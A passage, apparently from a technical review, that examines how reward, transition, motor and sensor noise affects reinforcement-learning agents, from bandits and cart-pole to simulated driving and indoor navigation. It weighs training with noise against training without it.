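Normally the reward is exactly −1 per step, so the learner does best by reaching the top quickly. Lan and colleagues drew the reward from a Gaussian distribution with mean −1 and raised the variance. The car's motion, the commands and the observed position stayed exact, so the best policy stayed the same. The team measured performance by the number of steps, which reward noise cannot change directly, so any slowdown comes entirely from the learner's brittleness to noise.

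Lan and colleagues compared Q-learning, double Q-learning, Averaged Q-learning and their own Maxmin Q-learning. Averaged Q-learning takes the mean of several estimates for each action, whereas Maxmin takes the smallest. Each method trained for 1,000 episodes and acted at random a tenth of the time. They repeated every test 100 times and chose the best of five step sizes separately for each method and noise level, so the failures cannot be explained by a step size that suited only rewards with little noise.

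At low variance, all four methods took a similar number of steps to reach the top. As the variance rose, Q-learning, Double Q-learning and Averaged Q-learning became much less stable than Maxmin. At the highest variance, Q-learning and Averaged Q-learning did not reach the top within 5,000 steps. Double Q-learning did, but some of its runs still took more than 400 steps after many episodes.

That noise level is uncertain because the main text gives σ = 50, but the appendix gives a *variance* of 50, or a σ of about 7. The second figure is more likely, because Lan and colleagues label their other noise levels by variance. Even at this lower level, the random part of each reward is typically several times larger than the penalty for a step.

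The failures are consistent with overestimation. Both methods that failed completely have an upward bias, and averaging reduces that bias without removing it. The task also has no discounting, so a bias can build up over every remaining step to the top.

But overestimation cannot be the whole explanation, since double Q-learning, which is known to underestimate values, also became unstable. Lan and colleagues calculate that the smallest of eight or more estimates varies less than a single estimate trained on all the data, so Maxmin may have done well partly because its values were steadier. For Mountain Car, they reported steps to the goal but did not compare the estimated values with the correct ones. The experiment therefore shows that some of the damage from noise is avoidable, but leaves the cause less clear.

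### Abandoning a good action after bad luck

Noise can also make a learner undervalue a good action. In *Adaptive Symmetric Reward Noising for Reinforcement Learning*, Vivanti, Sohlberg-Baris and colleagues (2019) ran 100 learners that each chose between two arms. The left arm always gives a reward of 0, while the right arm's reward averages 1 with a standard deviation of 2.5. Each learner started with a much higher value estimate for the right arm, so it began with the correct choice. The step size was 0.05, and exploration slowly decreased. All 100 learners eventually switched to the left arm, and none recovered.

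The mechanism is easiest to follow if an arm's value is its average reward. The estimate for the right arm then fluctuates around 1 with a standard deviation of 2.5 × √(0.05/1.95), or about 0.40. Falling below 0 takes an error of 2.5 standard deviations, which is rare at any given moment but almost certain to happen over thousands of pulls. The left arm then looks better, so the learner pulls it and receives exactly 0, as expected. The estimate for the right arm stays too low because only pulling that arm could correct it.

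Vivanti and colleagues call this the "Boring Areas Trap". A learner can escape if the poor option is also noisy, because a run of bad rewards may push its estimated value below that of the abandoned option. They followed one learner that did not explore, with a standard deviation of 0.5 for the left arm's rewards and 7 for the right arm's. It switched to the left arm at episode 40 and returned to the right arm at episode 320. During those 280 episodes, it earned about 0 per pull instead of the 1 available from the right arm.

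The permanent failure of all 100 learners is harder to explain if their values include future rewards, as in the update rule that Vivanti and colleagues give. With γ = 0.95, that rule multiplies the left arm's estimate by 0.9975 on each pull, as long as that estimate is the higher of the two. The left arm's estimate should therefore fall below any positive estimate for the right arm, and the learner should switch back to the right arm. The trap is easy to reproduce when each pull counts as a complete episode, but the 100% failure rate may not apply to tasks in which values build up over many steps.

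They also varied the noise on both arms, running 50 learners for 10,000 episodes at each combination. When the two arms were about equally noisy, all 50 ended on the right arm. When the right arm was much noisier than the left, most ended on the left. Adding noise to the worse arm could improve the learner's choices, so the total amount of noise is a poor predictor of the damage. A smaller step size makes a mistaken switch less likely.

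Correcting overestimation would not help here, since the good arm's estimated value is already too low. Taking the smaller of two estimates might even make the learner abandon that arm sooner. Continued exploration does help, because an occasional pull of the good arm gives its estimate a chance to recover. In Vivanti and colleagues' main experiment, exploration decreased over time, so this protection faded.

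Their remedy, adaptive symmetric reward noising (ASRN), deliberately adds noise to quiet rewards. During an initial period, the method sorts experiences into groups by how much each reward changed the estimates, and measures the standard deviation S_b of the rewards in each group b. It then adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation

N_b = √( S_max² − S_b² )

where S_max belongs to the noisiest group. If the left arm has a standard deviation of 0 and the right arm one of 2.5, the left arm receives noise of 2.5 and the right arm none. The averages stay the same, but the left arm's estimate now fluctuates as well, so the learner can escape. With this treatment, most of the 100 learners ended on the right arm.

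Vivanti and colleagues propose another mechanism for neural critics, the "Manipulative Consultant". A critic is trained to predict returns accurately, which is easier where rewards vary little. Vivanti (2021) shows in *Can Q-learning solve Multi Armed Bantids?* that the average squared error of a fully trained critic equals the variance of the reward, which in the two-arm task is 6.25 for the right arm and 0 for the left. He argues that further training would therefore push the critic towards values that favour the left arm.

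This argument is weaker than the case for the trap. An ordinary critic update reduces the error on experiences the robot has already collected. It does not account for how changing the values would steer the robot towards more predictable experiences. Vivanti and colleagues acknowledge that the prediction error had no effect on the policy in the bandit experiment. The calculation is still a useful warning that a critic's error may fall during training simply because the robot has retreated to a place where little happens.

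### A driving test with added reward noise

Vivanti and colleagues also tried ASRN on a simulated car in AirSim, a driving simulator with realistic graphics. A DQN steered the car through a suburban neighbourhood using one camera image at a time. It began with weights from supervised training in a different, open landscape. Training it for 2,500 games took about nine hours on one computer. One version had no added reward noise, another had the same noise of σ = 0.1 on all rewards, and a third used ASRN from game 1,000 onwards.

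The performance measure was the longest drive, in seconds, among the last 20 games, plotted as a smoothed curve. After game 1,000, the car with ASRN consistently drove for longer than the one without added noise. The car with equal noise everywhere did worse than both. This agrees with the bandit result that it matters where the noise is, and extends it to a neural network with camera input.

However, the driving test is weak evidence about the cause. Vivanti and colleagues describe one training process for each version, and DQN results can vary considerably between runs. The score is the longest of 20 drives, so a car with more erratic drives can score higher without driving better on average. They also did not compare the network's value estimates with the returns that the car obtained. ASRN may have freed the car from a trap, as they believe, or changed how it explored. The test adds noise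 only to the reward used in training, so it does not show how the car would cope with a blurred camera or imprecise steering.

### From small tasks to neural critics

The small experiments show that noise can create value errors, and that those errors can make the learner miss reward that was still available. Q-learning overrated the noisy region in the grid, whereas Vivanti and colleagues' learners underrated the noisy arm, so the results do not support a general rule that noise makes learners too optimistic. The difference comes partly from where the learner takes the maximum. Taking it over several noisy actions inflates the value of the option that leads to them. A single noisy action gets no such boost, and one run of bad luck can be enough for the learner to drop it.

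Both errors can occur in the same robot. It might overrate a route across rough ground because there are many ways to cross, and avoid a good but unreliable grip because it dropped the object a few times. Averaging the critic's errors over all actions could cancel them out and make the critic look accurate, so the comparison has to cover individual actions, including those the robot no longer takes. Testing an abandoned action means making the robot take it again, which is easy in a simulator but can be expensive on a physical machine.

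Neural critics add errors that a table cannot have. A lucky reward changes the value of only one action in one state of a table, but in a network it also changes the values of states that look similar. A noisy patch of ground could therefore distort the robot's value estimates for less noisy ground nearby. The Mountain Car experiment by Lan and colleagues has a mild form of this problem, because it used overlapping grids in which neighbouring positions share part of their estimates. Döring and colleagues left such errors out of their theory because they considered the usual assumption of independent random errors too specific.

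Success in a small task is also a poor guide to which correction will work with a neural critic. In the grid world, ADDQ had smaller errors than Maxmin with two, four, six or eight estimates. On simulated robots, Döring and colleagues found that ADDQ performed far worse than taking the smaller of two critics' values, a method related to Maxmin. Those robots had almost no environmental noise, so most of the error came from the networks.

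The noise in these experiments also differs from most of the noise that a robot encounters. All of the experiments except Omura and colleagues' five-state task add noise to the reward, which makes the avoidable loss easy to see. When noise in its motors or sensors makes a robot perform worse, part of the loss may be unavoidable, and a wrong value estimate is only one possible cause of the rest.

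## Noise during training compared with noise after training

Common advice in robot learning is to train a policy with the noise it will encounter in use. On the wet bridge, training with noise gives the robot a chance to discover the detour, but it also makes the robot's experience less reliable. To see which effect is larger, researchers can train one policy with noise and one without, then test both under the same noise.

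This comparison also gives a lower limit on J*(σ), the best possible return under noise. Suppose that under noise, the policy from clean training gets a return of 0.9 and the policy from noisy training gets 0.3. J*(σ) is then at least 0.9, so the policy from noisy training fell at least 0.6 short of the best possible return.

### Cart-pole policies trained without noise

*Characterising the Robustness of Reinforcement Learning for Continuous Control using Disturbance Injection* (Glossop, Panerati and colleagues, 2022) uses the cart-pole task, in which a cart slides along a rail to keep a hinged pole upright. The policy receives the cart's position and speed and the pole's angle and rate of turning, and applies a force to the cart. The researchers trained policies with PPO, SAC and two methods designed for robustness. Robust adversarial reinforcement learning (RARL) trains a second policy,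 the adversary, to push the robot off balance. RAP, a later version, draws its adversary from a population so that the robot does not adapt to just one.

Apart from these adversaries, training involved no disturbances. Glossop and colleagues then tested each policy on 25 episodes per setting, always from the same starting position. They disturbed the dynamics (by tapping the pole), the actions or the observations. An episode of L steps, with L at most 250, scores

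score = (1/L) Σ exp(−cost)

where the cost at each step grows with the squared distance from the goal and the squared error in the force. A perfect episode scores 1.

Dividing the total reward by the episode length L can give a failed policy a higher score than a successful one. A policy that earns 0.95 per step but drops the pole after 20 steps scores 0.95, while one that balances it for all 250 steps at 0.80 per step scores only 0.80. Glossop (2022) notes in *Benchmarking Robustness of Reinforcement Learning Approaches using safe-control-gym* that SAC sometimes scored higher because it failed quickly. Small differences between the methods are therefore unreliable.

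White noise, which is independent from one step to the next, lowered scores gradually. When it was applied to the dynamics, the scores of all four methods fell roughly linearly. Noise on actions and observations did less harm, and the adversarial methods had no consistent advantage. PPO scored highest at high levels of observation noise. Under action noise, RAP ranks first in the paper, but RARL ranks first in Glossop's blog post on the experiments.

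A sustained push beginning two steps into the episode caused a sudden decline in performance. PPO kept an almost perfect score until the extra force on the cart reached about 5 newtons. Glossop shows SAC dropping the pole at 4.5 newtons while PPO steadies it, so SAC's failure at that level was avoidable. The best method in this test had no special training for robustness.

The test itself probably explains part of the difference in shape. Every episode with a sustained push has the same starting position and the same push, so nearly all 25 succeed or fail together. White noise differs between episodes, so as σ rises, the share of episodes in which the pole can't be recovered may grow gradually. Their average then falls smoothly even if each pole drops suddenly. A gradual curve therefore doesn't guarantee that a single robot will fail gradually.

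How long an error lasts also matters. A two-step pulse in the actions or dynamics could topple the pole, but the same pulse in the observations had almost no effect, even when it was very large, because the policy chose poor actions for only two steps before it received the true state again. Repeating sawtooth and triangle waves in the observations soon reduced every method's score to zero. White noise shifts the readings in both directions and partly cancels out, whereas a slow wave shifts them in the same direction for many steps.

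### Training on a noisy cart-pole

Glossop and colleagues next trained PPO and RAP for a million steps at several levels of white noise and tested each policy at several levels. They show the results as heat maps, with training noise on one axis and test noise on the other. Policies trained without noise almost always scored highest, even in noisy tests, so the best scores for those tests were rarely on the diagonal, where training and test noise match.

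The damage depended on where the noise entered:

- With noise on the dynamics, scores fell gradually as training noise rose. Heavy training noise helped slightly when test noise was also heavy, but the scores stayed well below those of undisturbed policies.
- With noise on the actions, training noise made little difference except at certain high levels, where scores dropped sharply.
- With noise on the observations, scores fell to nearly zero as soon as training included it.

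The collapse when PPO was trained with observation noise is the clearest case of avoidable loss. Policies trained without noise handled white noise in their observations well, so the noisy readings still contained enough information to balance the pole, but PPO failed to learn the skill from them.

PPO takes no maximum over Q-values, so ordinary maximisation bias cannot explain this collapse. A different value error might, since a wrong reading makes PPO judge an action against the wrong V(s). Learning settings that suit only clean data could also cause the collapse. The heat maps show only scores, so they cannot distinguish between these causes.

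Too little training is a less likely explanation, at least for noise on the dynamics. Glossop and colleagues repeated that test with PPO after 0.5, 1.5 and 2 million training steps. The policies trained with noise did not catch up, and the small benefit of heavy training noise shrank as training continued. The researchers suggest that the learner could not master the cart-pole and the noise at the same time.

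### Varying the robot instead

Domain randomisation gave better results in the same study. Glossop and colleagues trained PPO on cart-poles with random pole lengths, pole masses and cart masses. The pole length, normally 0.5, varied from 0.3 to 0.7 in the narrow range, 0.1 to 1.0 in the medium range, and 0.1 to 3.0 in the wide range. The table gives the root-mean-square error, so lower is better.

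| Cart-poles in training | No disturbance | Observation and action noise | Taps on the pole |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal only | 0.18 | 2.53 | 20.58 |
| Narrow range | 0.15 | 0.50 | 9.99 |
| Medium range | 0.16 | 0.63 | 2.35 |
| Wide range | 0.28 | 0.35 | 1.51 |

The widest range cut the error under taps by a factor of almost 14 but somewhat increased the error without disturbance. The improvement under observation and action noise is less certain. Ordinary PPO's error of 2.53 has a spread of ±5.96, so a few very bad results may account for most of that error.

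PPO's policies became more tolerant of this kind of noise even though their training included none of it. One possible reason is that a heavy pole is difficult but predictable. The same push always has the same result, so PPO can still identify which actions work while it learns stronger corrections. Random taps make those actions harder to identify.

Training against an adversary also helped against disturbances similar to the adversary's. RARL's adversary taps the pole, and under random taps of one strength, RARL had an error of 8.1, compared with 20.1 for PPO. Without any disturbance, however, RARL's error was 3.0 and PPO's was 0.2. The taps raised RARL's error less partly because it was already less accurate on the undisturbed task. RARL's advantage may not have shown up in the main tests because exp(−cost) is close to zero for any large error, so it hardly changes as a large error grows.

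Neither remedy transferred fully to a harder robot, the supplement's simulated quadrotor, which follows a circle of half a metre in radius. PPO with domain randomisation never reached the low error of ordinary PPO during training, and it had no clear advantage under disturbance. RARL and RAP outperformed PPO only against the kinds of disturbance that their adversaries had used.

### Noise in training only

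In *MDP Playground*, Rajan, Borja Diaz and colleagues (2019) measured learning under noise separately from performance under noise. Their main test task has eight states and eight actions, and each reward is worth 1. *Transition noise* of 0.02 means that the learner lands in a random state other than the intended one on 2% of steps. They trained DQN and an extended version called Rainbow for 20,000 steps. They trained A3C, a method that estimates state values and collects experience from several copies of the task at once, for 150,000 steps. After training with noise, they tested every learner without it.

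Scores during training fell gradually as transition noise rose, and even a level of 0.02 caused a clear loss. Scores from later tests without noise fell much less. Many of the learners had therefore found good policies that scored badly only while the noise was present.

The unavoidable part of the loss during training can be large. Two of the eight states end the episode, and a good policy avoids them. Noise sends the learner to one of the seven unintended states, so at a noise level of 0.02 the chance of an accidental ending is 0.02 × 2/7, or about 0.6% per step. Over 100 steps, the chance is about 44%. Even a perfect policy would therefore lose much of its training score, then recover all of it once the noise stopped. Anyone who judged these learners by their training curves would mistake this loss for brittleness.

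Reward noise did less damage during training. Learners still made progress with σ = 1, which is as large as the reward itself. The same σ could have a quite different effect on a task with rarer rewards, so this result does not show that reward noise is harmless in general.

A3C performed better in the noise-free test after training with transition noise than after training without it. Rajan and colleagues suspect that A3C explored too little and that the noise pushed it into states it would otherwise have missed. The benefit was clear only when reward noise was at σ = 1 or below. They saw similar gains in some Atari games and note that a little transition noise works almost like deliberate random exploration. An improvement after noisy training may therefore show only that a learner trained without noise needed to explore more.

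The researchers also ran Q-learning, double Q-learning and SARSA with values in tables, and report broadly similar patterns. SARSA's target uses the value of the action it takes next rather than the largest value, but a learner that usually takes its highest-rated action will usually use the largest value anyway. The SARSA result is therefore limited evidence against maximisation bias. Double Q-learning is a better control because it corrects the upward bias. Its similar pattern suggests that removing this bias does not remove the effect of noise, but does not show how much the correction helped.

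### The Indoor-Training Effect

Because Rajan and colleagues tested without noise, their results cannot show whether noisy training prepares a learner for noisy use. Bono, Madan and colleagues (2024) tested this in *The Indoor-Training Effect*, using 60 variants of simplified Pac-Man, Pong and Breakout. They compared learners trained and tested in the same noisy game with learners that trained in the original game and met the noise only in the test. The title refers to the idea that a beginner might learn tennis strokes better indoors, away from the wind.

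Bono and colleagues add a Gaussian random number δ to the probability p of each possible next state and rescale the results to sum to 1. For a game with N states, the new probability is

p′ = (Np + δ) / (N + Σδ)

The noise levels were σ = 0.1 and σ = 0.5, which are easier to interpret as the chance that a move sends the game to an arbitrary state. If negative values of δ count as zero, the average δ is about 0.4σ, so this chance is about 0.4σ/(1 + 0.4σ). That is 4% per move at σ = 0.1 and 17%, or about one move in six, at σ = 0.5.

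The researchers trained 500 learners per condition for 1,000 games each, using Q-learning or SARSA with two exploration methods. In many of the variants, learners trained without noise scored higher in the noisy test than those trained with it. The result held at both noise levels and also appeared in games with more natural changes, such as ghosts that teleport, and in a supplementary test with 50 DQN learners trained for 10,000 games.

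The size of the advantage is harder to judge. Bono and colleagues present it as learning curves, with p-values below 0.001. With 500 learners in each group, a difference of about a fifth of a standard deviation is enough to reach that threshold, so the p-values alone do not show that the benefit is large. The margin was smaller in the Pong variants with altered paddles than in Pac-Man.

To explain the effect, the researchers listed every pair of state and action that each kind of learner had tried. Clean training tended to work better when both kinds had tried nearly the same pairs, and noisy training when each had tried many pairs that the other had not. This makes sense if noise exposes the learner to situations that never occur in the clean game but also makes its value estimates less accurate. When clean training already covers the useful situations, adding noise would only make the estimates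 worse.

One of their statistics does not fit this account. They report a correlation of 0.43 in Pac-Man and 0.26 in Pong between the difference in pairs tried and the clean learners' lead in reward. By their definitions, a positive correlation means that clean training did better when the two kinds of learner had tried different pairs. The group averages suggest the opposite, so the sign may be an error, but the exploration account needs an independent check.

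Training with this kind of noise also has little benefit, because the noise seldom changes which move is best. A jump to an arbitrary state is about equally likely whatever the player does, so it changes the value of every action by a similar amount. It makes distant rewards less certain, much like a lower discount factor. The result might be different with a slippery floor that makes one route more dangerous than another.

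More experience could also shrink the gap but might not close it. Bono and colleagues used a constant step size of 0.05, so the value estimates keep fluctuating and a learning curve can level off below the best possible score.

### Motor noise and a teacher that sees the true state

In *To Distill or Decide?*, Song, Rohatgi and colleagues (2025) studied noise in a setting closer to modern robotics. A simulator provides the robot's exact state, but the finished policy may receive only recent camera frames. One solution is *expert distillation*, which trains an expert given the true state, then trains a student to copy the expert's actions from the camera frames. The alternative is to apply reinforcement learning directly to the frames.

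The researchers compared direct reinforcement learning with distillation, in which a student policy learns from an expert, in simulated walking tasks. With deterministic dynamics, a student that could query the expert for actions in the situations it reached did best in all three tasks and learned faster. They then added Gaussian motor noise with σ = 0.1, 0.2 or 0.3 to a humanoid and a dog, and tested policies that received two, three or four frames. As the noise rose, direct reinforcement learning improved relative to distillation and did better at the higher levels. More frames sometimes helped direct learning but did not help the student.

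Memory can make up for noisy observations, and a theoretical bound gives a reason. Suppose a sensor gives a misleading reading with probability δ and the robot has S possible states. The error from estimating the state from only the last L readings is then at most 2√S(8δ)^(L/2). If 1% of readings are misleading, each extra reading multiplies this bound by about 0.28, even when the robot's movements are random.

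The student also has to act under uncertainty, which its expert never does. If a robot on the bridge gets readings that fit both the left and the right edge, the expert would steer right at the left edge and left at the right edge, so a student that averages the two commands goes straight on. A policy trained by reinforcement learning can learn to slow down instead. When movement is deterministic, a few good readings are enough to locate the robot, and the student no longer has to average conflicting commands. Motor noise keeps making the robot's position uncertain again, and in the worst case the student cannot match the expert however much memory it has.

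Song and colleagues then trained experts with noise of σ = 0.1, 0.2, 0.3, 0.4 and 0.5, and distilled each one in an environment with σ = 0.2. Some of the experts trained with more noise produced better students than the expert trained at σ = 0.2, by a substantial margin for the humanoid and a modest one for the dog. The advantage disappeared when the test environment had no motor noise.

The likely reason is that heavy motor noise teaches the expert to act similarly in similar states, so a student that mistakes one state for a similar one still chooses nearly the right action. Song and colleagues regard the result as a proof of concept. It supports adding extra noise when training the expert, but does not show that a policy trained by reinforcement learning alone should be trained with more noise than it will face in use.

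### When to train with the expected noise

These results conflict less than they appear to, because noisy training has a benefit and a cost that vary between tasks. Let π₀ be the policy from clean training and π_σ the one from training at noise level σ. The advantage of noisy training, in a test at that level, is

J(π_σ, σ) − J(π₀, σ) = [ J*(σ) − J(π₀, σ) ] − [ J*(σ) − J(π_σ, σ) ]

The first bracket is how much the clean-trained policy loses because it was trained without noise, and the second is how much the noise-trained policy loses because it learned imperfectly from noisy experience. On the bridge with a 5% chance of falling at each step, the first bracket is 0.28, so training with noise gives the better policy as long as the loss from imperfect learning is smaller than that. With a 1% chance of falling, the first bracket is zero, and training with noise cannot help a robot that already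 learned the best route without it.

Cart-pole resembles the second case. The right response to a leaning pole is much the same with or without white noise, so a policy trained without noise learns most of what it needs. The advice is more promising where noise changes the best decision, for example by making a narrow passage too risky, or where noise leads to situations that never occur in noise-free training.

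How much noise harms training depends on its type. Action noise leaves the robot's readings accurate, so the learner can still see the result of each movement, and training with it did little harm on the cart-pole at most noise levels. Observation noise corrupts the information from which the policy learns, and training with it eliminated almost the entire score. Memory may reduce this loss by letting the policy combine several readings. However, a lack of memory cannot fully explain the loss on the cart-pole, because policies trained without noise handled noisy observations there using one reading at a time.

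Training length probably matters more for the table-based games than for the cart-pole, where doubling training to two million steps did not help under dynamics noise. Glossop and colleagues did not report the same test for observation noise, so longer training might still help there. Another option is to train the robot on the basic skill without disturbance and add noise later, as in fine-tuning with simulated faults.

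In practice, it is better to tune the training noise than to match it to the noise the robot will face in use. A team can measure the robot's noise, train policies at several noise levels, including zero, and test them all at the measured level. The best training level was usually zero for the cart-pole, and it was above the test level for the walking experts.

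## Simulated driving and navigation under rising noise

On the cart-pole, PPO policies trained without noise coped well with white noise in their readings. A car has less room for error, because it must judge the gaps to other vehicles and one misjudgement can end the drive. Tests in simulated traffic and indoor navigation can therefore show whether the cart-pole results carry over to tasks closer to real use. The AirSim car experiment can't show this, because only its rewards were noisy.

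Several of these tests add noise only after the critic has finished learning, so the noise cannot have inflated its learned estimates. A policy trained with PPO no longer uses the critic at that point, and it does worse because it responds to wrong readings. A DQN still computes Q-values for every decision, and a wrong reading can change all of them. The highest Q-value may then belong to a poor action, even if the network learned the correct value of every action during training.

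### Noisy readings on the road

In a bachelor's thesis at Delft University of Technology, *Evaluating and Enhancing the Robustness of Proximal Policy Optimization to Test-Time Corruptions*, Rodić (2025) trained PPO in highway-env, a basic simulator in which a car changes lane and speed among other vehicles. Each version of PPO was trained for 100,000 steps with five random seeds. To measure how driving performance changes with noise, Rodić then added Gaussian noise to the observed positions and speeds, raising σ from 0 to 0.5 in steps of 0.1, and ran 100 test episodes at each level.

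The average return of ordinary PPO fell from about 30 without noise to about 10 at σ = 0.5. A version also trained with noisy observations still achieved over 18 at that noise level, so ordinary PPO was at least 8 points short of the best possible return under the same noise. Rodić gives the training noise as 0.1 in one place and 0.2 in another, so the thesis is a poor guide to how much noise to train with.

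Rodić also tested the four versions on a cart-pole, where training with observation noise again made PPO more robust. Glossop and colleagues had seen PPO's score drop to nearly zero on their cart-pole after the same kind of training. Rodić's policy only chooses whether to push left or right, whereas theirs sets the exact force. Training with observation noise therefore does not always ruin PPO, even on similar tasks.

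Memory had a mixed effect. On the highway, PPO with memory earned 4.9 points less than ordinary PPO at σ = 0.1, but 3.6 points more at σ = 0.5. On the cart-pole, PPO with memory earned about 270 without noise and about 290 at σ = 0.5, while ordinary PPO fell from nearly 500 to about 160. Rodić's robustness score divides the average return across all noise levels by the return without noise. PPO with memory ranks first on this score for the cart-pole, even though it balanced the pole for far less time than ordinary PPO when there was no noise.

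*Learning Safe Autonomous Driving Policies Using Predictive Safety Representations* (Keswani and Bhattacharyya, 2025) used more realistic scenes. It replayed recorded traffic from the Waymo Open Motion Dataset in the MetaDrive simulator, where other vehicles react to the learner's car. The car detects obstacles with a simulated lidar sensor that gives 120 distance readings with a range of 50 metres. One of the training methods was constrained policy optimisation (CPO), which seeks the highest return among policies whose expected safety cost stays below a limit. Each step with a collision adds 2 to the safety cost, as does each step off the road.

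The policies trained without noise for 3.84 million steps, with four random seeds. Keswani and Bhattacharyya then added Gaussian noise to the lidar readings and tested the policies on 500 scenes per noise level. CPO's average cost rose from about 2 to over 10, even at relatively low noise levels. A version of CPO that also received a prediction of upcoming danger as input kept its average cost below 3 at every level.

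An average cost of 10 corresponds to about five unsafe steps per scene. A car that stays off the road for five steps incurs the same cost as one that has five brief collisions, so the rise could reflect more accidents, longer ones or both. Costs were also uneven without noise. CPO's average of 2.0 had a standard deviation of 6.4, which suggests that a small share of scenes accounted for much of the total.

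A separate network, trained on past drives, predicts danger. For each moment of a drive, a program counts the steps until the next collision or departure from the road, up to 60. It sorts the counts into bins two steps wide, and the network learns the probability of each bin. The labels come from what happened later in the drive, so this network does not bootstrap.

CPO could have avoided most of the increase in cost, since the version with predictions kept its cost low under the same noise. Keswani and Bhattacharyya suggest that the predictions steady the car's actions. They compared each version's actions with and without noise, using 100 observations per noise level. The prediction reduced the variance of the actions by 79.7 percentage points at σ = 0.1, but by only 3.5 points at σ = 0.01. The readings run from 0 to 1, so if they are proportional to distance, these noise levels correspond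 to errors of 5 metres and half a metre. Steadier actions could explain the benefit of the prediction when the errors are large, but hardly when they are around half a metre.

Caution may explain part of the difference. Without noise, the version with predictions had a cost of 1.5 but reached its destination in only 82% of scenes, compared with 88% for ordinary CPO.

In noise-free tests on NuPlan, another collection of recorded traffic, the prediction cut CPO's cost from 3.3 to 1.3 but more than doubled the cost of two other methods. Keswani and Bhattacharyya based their significance tests on differences between 1,000 scenes, not between independent training runs, so a low p-value is weak evidence that a newly trained car would show the same benefit.

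### Predicted and actual danger

CPO and similar methods use a critic to predict future costs. If the policy favours actions with low predicted costs, noise in training could make the critic underestimate them. Suppose the limit is 2, the critic predicts a cost of 1.5, and the car actually incurs 3. A learner that relies on this prediction will keep optimising for reward when it should be making the car drive more carefully. Checking the actual costs of the latest drives against the limit would reveal the problem.

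Predicted and actual costs can also differ because conditions change after training. If we ignore discounting, even a perfect critic for CPO's noise-free training would have predicted a cost of about 2, while the car incurred over 10 in the noisy test.

To rule this out, researchers would have to train and test a car at each noise level and check whether the gap grows with the noise. Keswani and Bhattacharyya trained without noise and reported the costs the car incurred, not those the critic predicted. Their results show a large avoidable loss of safety under noise but do not link it to an error in the critic.

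### Uncertain position and imprecise motors

Indoor navigation allows a closer look at the avoidable part of the loss. *On Embodied Visual Navigation in Real Environments Through Habitat* (Rosano, Furnari and colleagues, 2020) uses the Habitat simulator with a 3D scan of a 150-square-metre office. The robot receives a camera image and the goal's position relative to itself. It can move forward 25 centimetres, turn 10 degrees or stop. It succeeds if it stops within 20 centimetres of the goal in at most 200 steps. The policy has a memory and is trained with DD-PPO, a version of PPO that runs on many processors at once.

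Rosano and colleagues added Gaussian noise to the robot's measured position, to its movements or to both, using these standard deviations:

| Noise level | Position error | Motor error |
|---|---|---|
| Small | 20 cm and 7° | 5 cm and 5° |
| Medium | 40 cm and 15° | 10 cm and 10° |
| Large | 80 cm and 30° | 20 cm and 20° |

The medium motor noise comes from measurements of a real robot, and the medium position noise matches the typical error of an indoor positioning system that uses images. The researchers first trained policies without noise, then trained them further with each kind of noise. They tested every policy on the same 1,000 routes. Without noise, the robot succeeded on 99.1% of them. Its success rates under noise were:

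| Noise in the test | Trained without noise | Trained with the same noise |
|---|---|---|
| Position, small | 89.1% | 93.8% |
| Position, medium | 56.6% | 79.1% |
| Position, large | 18.7% | 41.3% |
| Motors, small | 98.9% | 98.2% |
| Motors, medium | 97.0% | 97.4% |
| Motors, large | 88.6% | 93.4% |
| Both, small | 87.4% | 89.5% |
| Both, medium | 51.0% | 52.9% |
| Both, large | 16.2% | 27.9% |

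Motor noise did little harm to performance, even though the typical error at the medium level was as large as a whole turn. The robot could correct one bad turn with the next, as long as its position readings were accurate.

Some of the loss from position noise is unavoidable. Suppose the errors are independent in the two horizontal directions, and the robot stops as soon as a single reading places it at the goal. The probability that it is really within 20 centimetres is

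P(success) = 1 − exp( −20² / (2σ²) )

with σ in centimetres. This gives 39% for small noise, 12% for medium noise and 3% for large noise. The robot did much better than this at every level, presumably because it also used its camera and its memory of earlier readings.

Training with medium position noise raised the success rate by 22.5 percentage points, just over half of the 42.5 points that the policy trained without noise had lost. The policy trained without noise often stopped far from the goal, whereas most failures of the policy trained with noise were near misses. Much of the avoidable loss therefore came from going to the wrong part of the office, and the remaining loss came mostly from the difficulty of judging the last few centimetres.

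Noise training helped far less when position and motor noise occurred together. At the medium noise level it added only 1.9 points, which could be due to chance. One possible reason is that imprecise motors make earlier readings less useful, as in the walking tasks of Song and colleagues. Another is that a good policy existed but the robot failed to learn it from such noisy experience. The success rates alone are not enough to tell which explanation is right.

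Rosano and colleagues then replaced each simulated camera image with the nearest match from a collection of photographs taken in the same office. They trained all policies for the same amount of time and measured performance by SPL, which multiplies each success by the length of the shortest route divided by the length of the route taken. With photographs, training with noise lowered SPL at all three noise levels. Under small position and motor noise, SPL was 0.66 for the policy trained without noise and 0.47 for the one trained with it. Under large noise, the scores were 0.15 and 0.08.

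Rosano and colleagues suspect that photographs make the task harder. The nearest photograph also shows the office from a slightly different place, which adds another mismatch between what the robot sees and where it is. The office and noise levels were the same as before, so matching the training noise to the test noise does not guarantee success even for one robot in one building. Rosano and colleagues report one result per setting without giving the number of training runs, and they did not compare the critic's estimates with the returns.

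Errors in measured movement can do more harm if the robot stores its surroundings in a map. *EgoMap* (Beeching, Dibangoye and colleagues, 2020) gives a simulated robot a map centred on itself. At each step, the program shifts and rotates the map to match the robot's measured movement, then adds the new camera observations. If the measured turns have independent errors of 1 degree, the map's rotation is typically wrong by about 10 degrees after 100 steps. An object 5 metres away then appears almost 90 centimetres from its true position.

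New observations can limit this drift. Where new and stored information overlap, the program weights the stored information 0.9 and the new information 0.1, so after ten more observations of the same place, the old information has a weight of 0.9¹⁰, or about 0.35. Objects out of view receive no such correction. Beeching and colleagues report that their robot tolerates errors of up to 10% in its actions.

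### Learning among moving obstacles

Randomness can also come from other road users. *Deep RL for Autonomous Robots* (Andersson and Doherty, 2019) presents a very simple test of this kind for PPO. A robot has to stay near the centre of a 3-metre square while avoiding up to three round obstacles. It sets its velocity directly, so it has no complicated body to control, and it moves about twice as fast as the obstacles. The reward falls with distance from the centre and includes a heavy penalty for collisions.

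When the obstacles stood still and the robot always started from nearly the same place, PPO learned the task within about 500,000 steps. With random starting positions and obstacles that moved towards random destinations, it needed at least ten times as much experience. After 40 million steps, equivalent to 46 days of continuous movement, the robot still had a hard collision every five to ten minutes. Andersson and Doherty counted a collision as hard if the robot overlapped an obstacle by more than 20%. They trained some robots for up to 120 million steps with more cautious settings, but the collision rate improved only slightly.

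Many of these collisions were probably avoidable. Andersson and Doherty point out that policies trained by imitation had already handled harder versions of the task safely. The comparison does not show how much of the extra training time was due to the moving obstacles, because the random starting positions also meant that the robot had to learn to act in many more situations.

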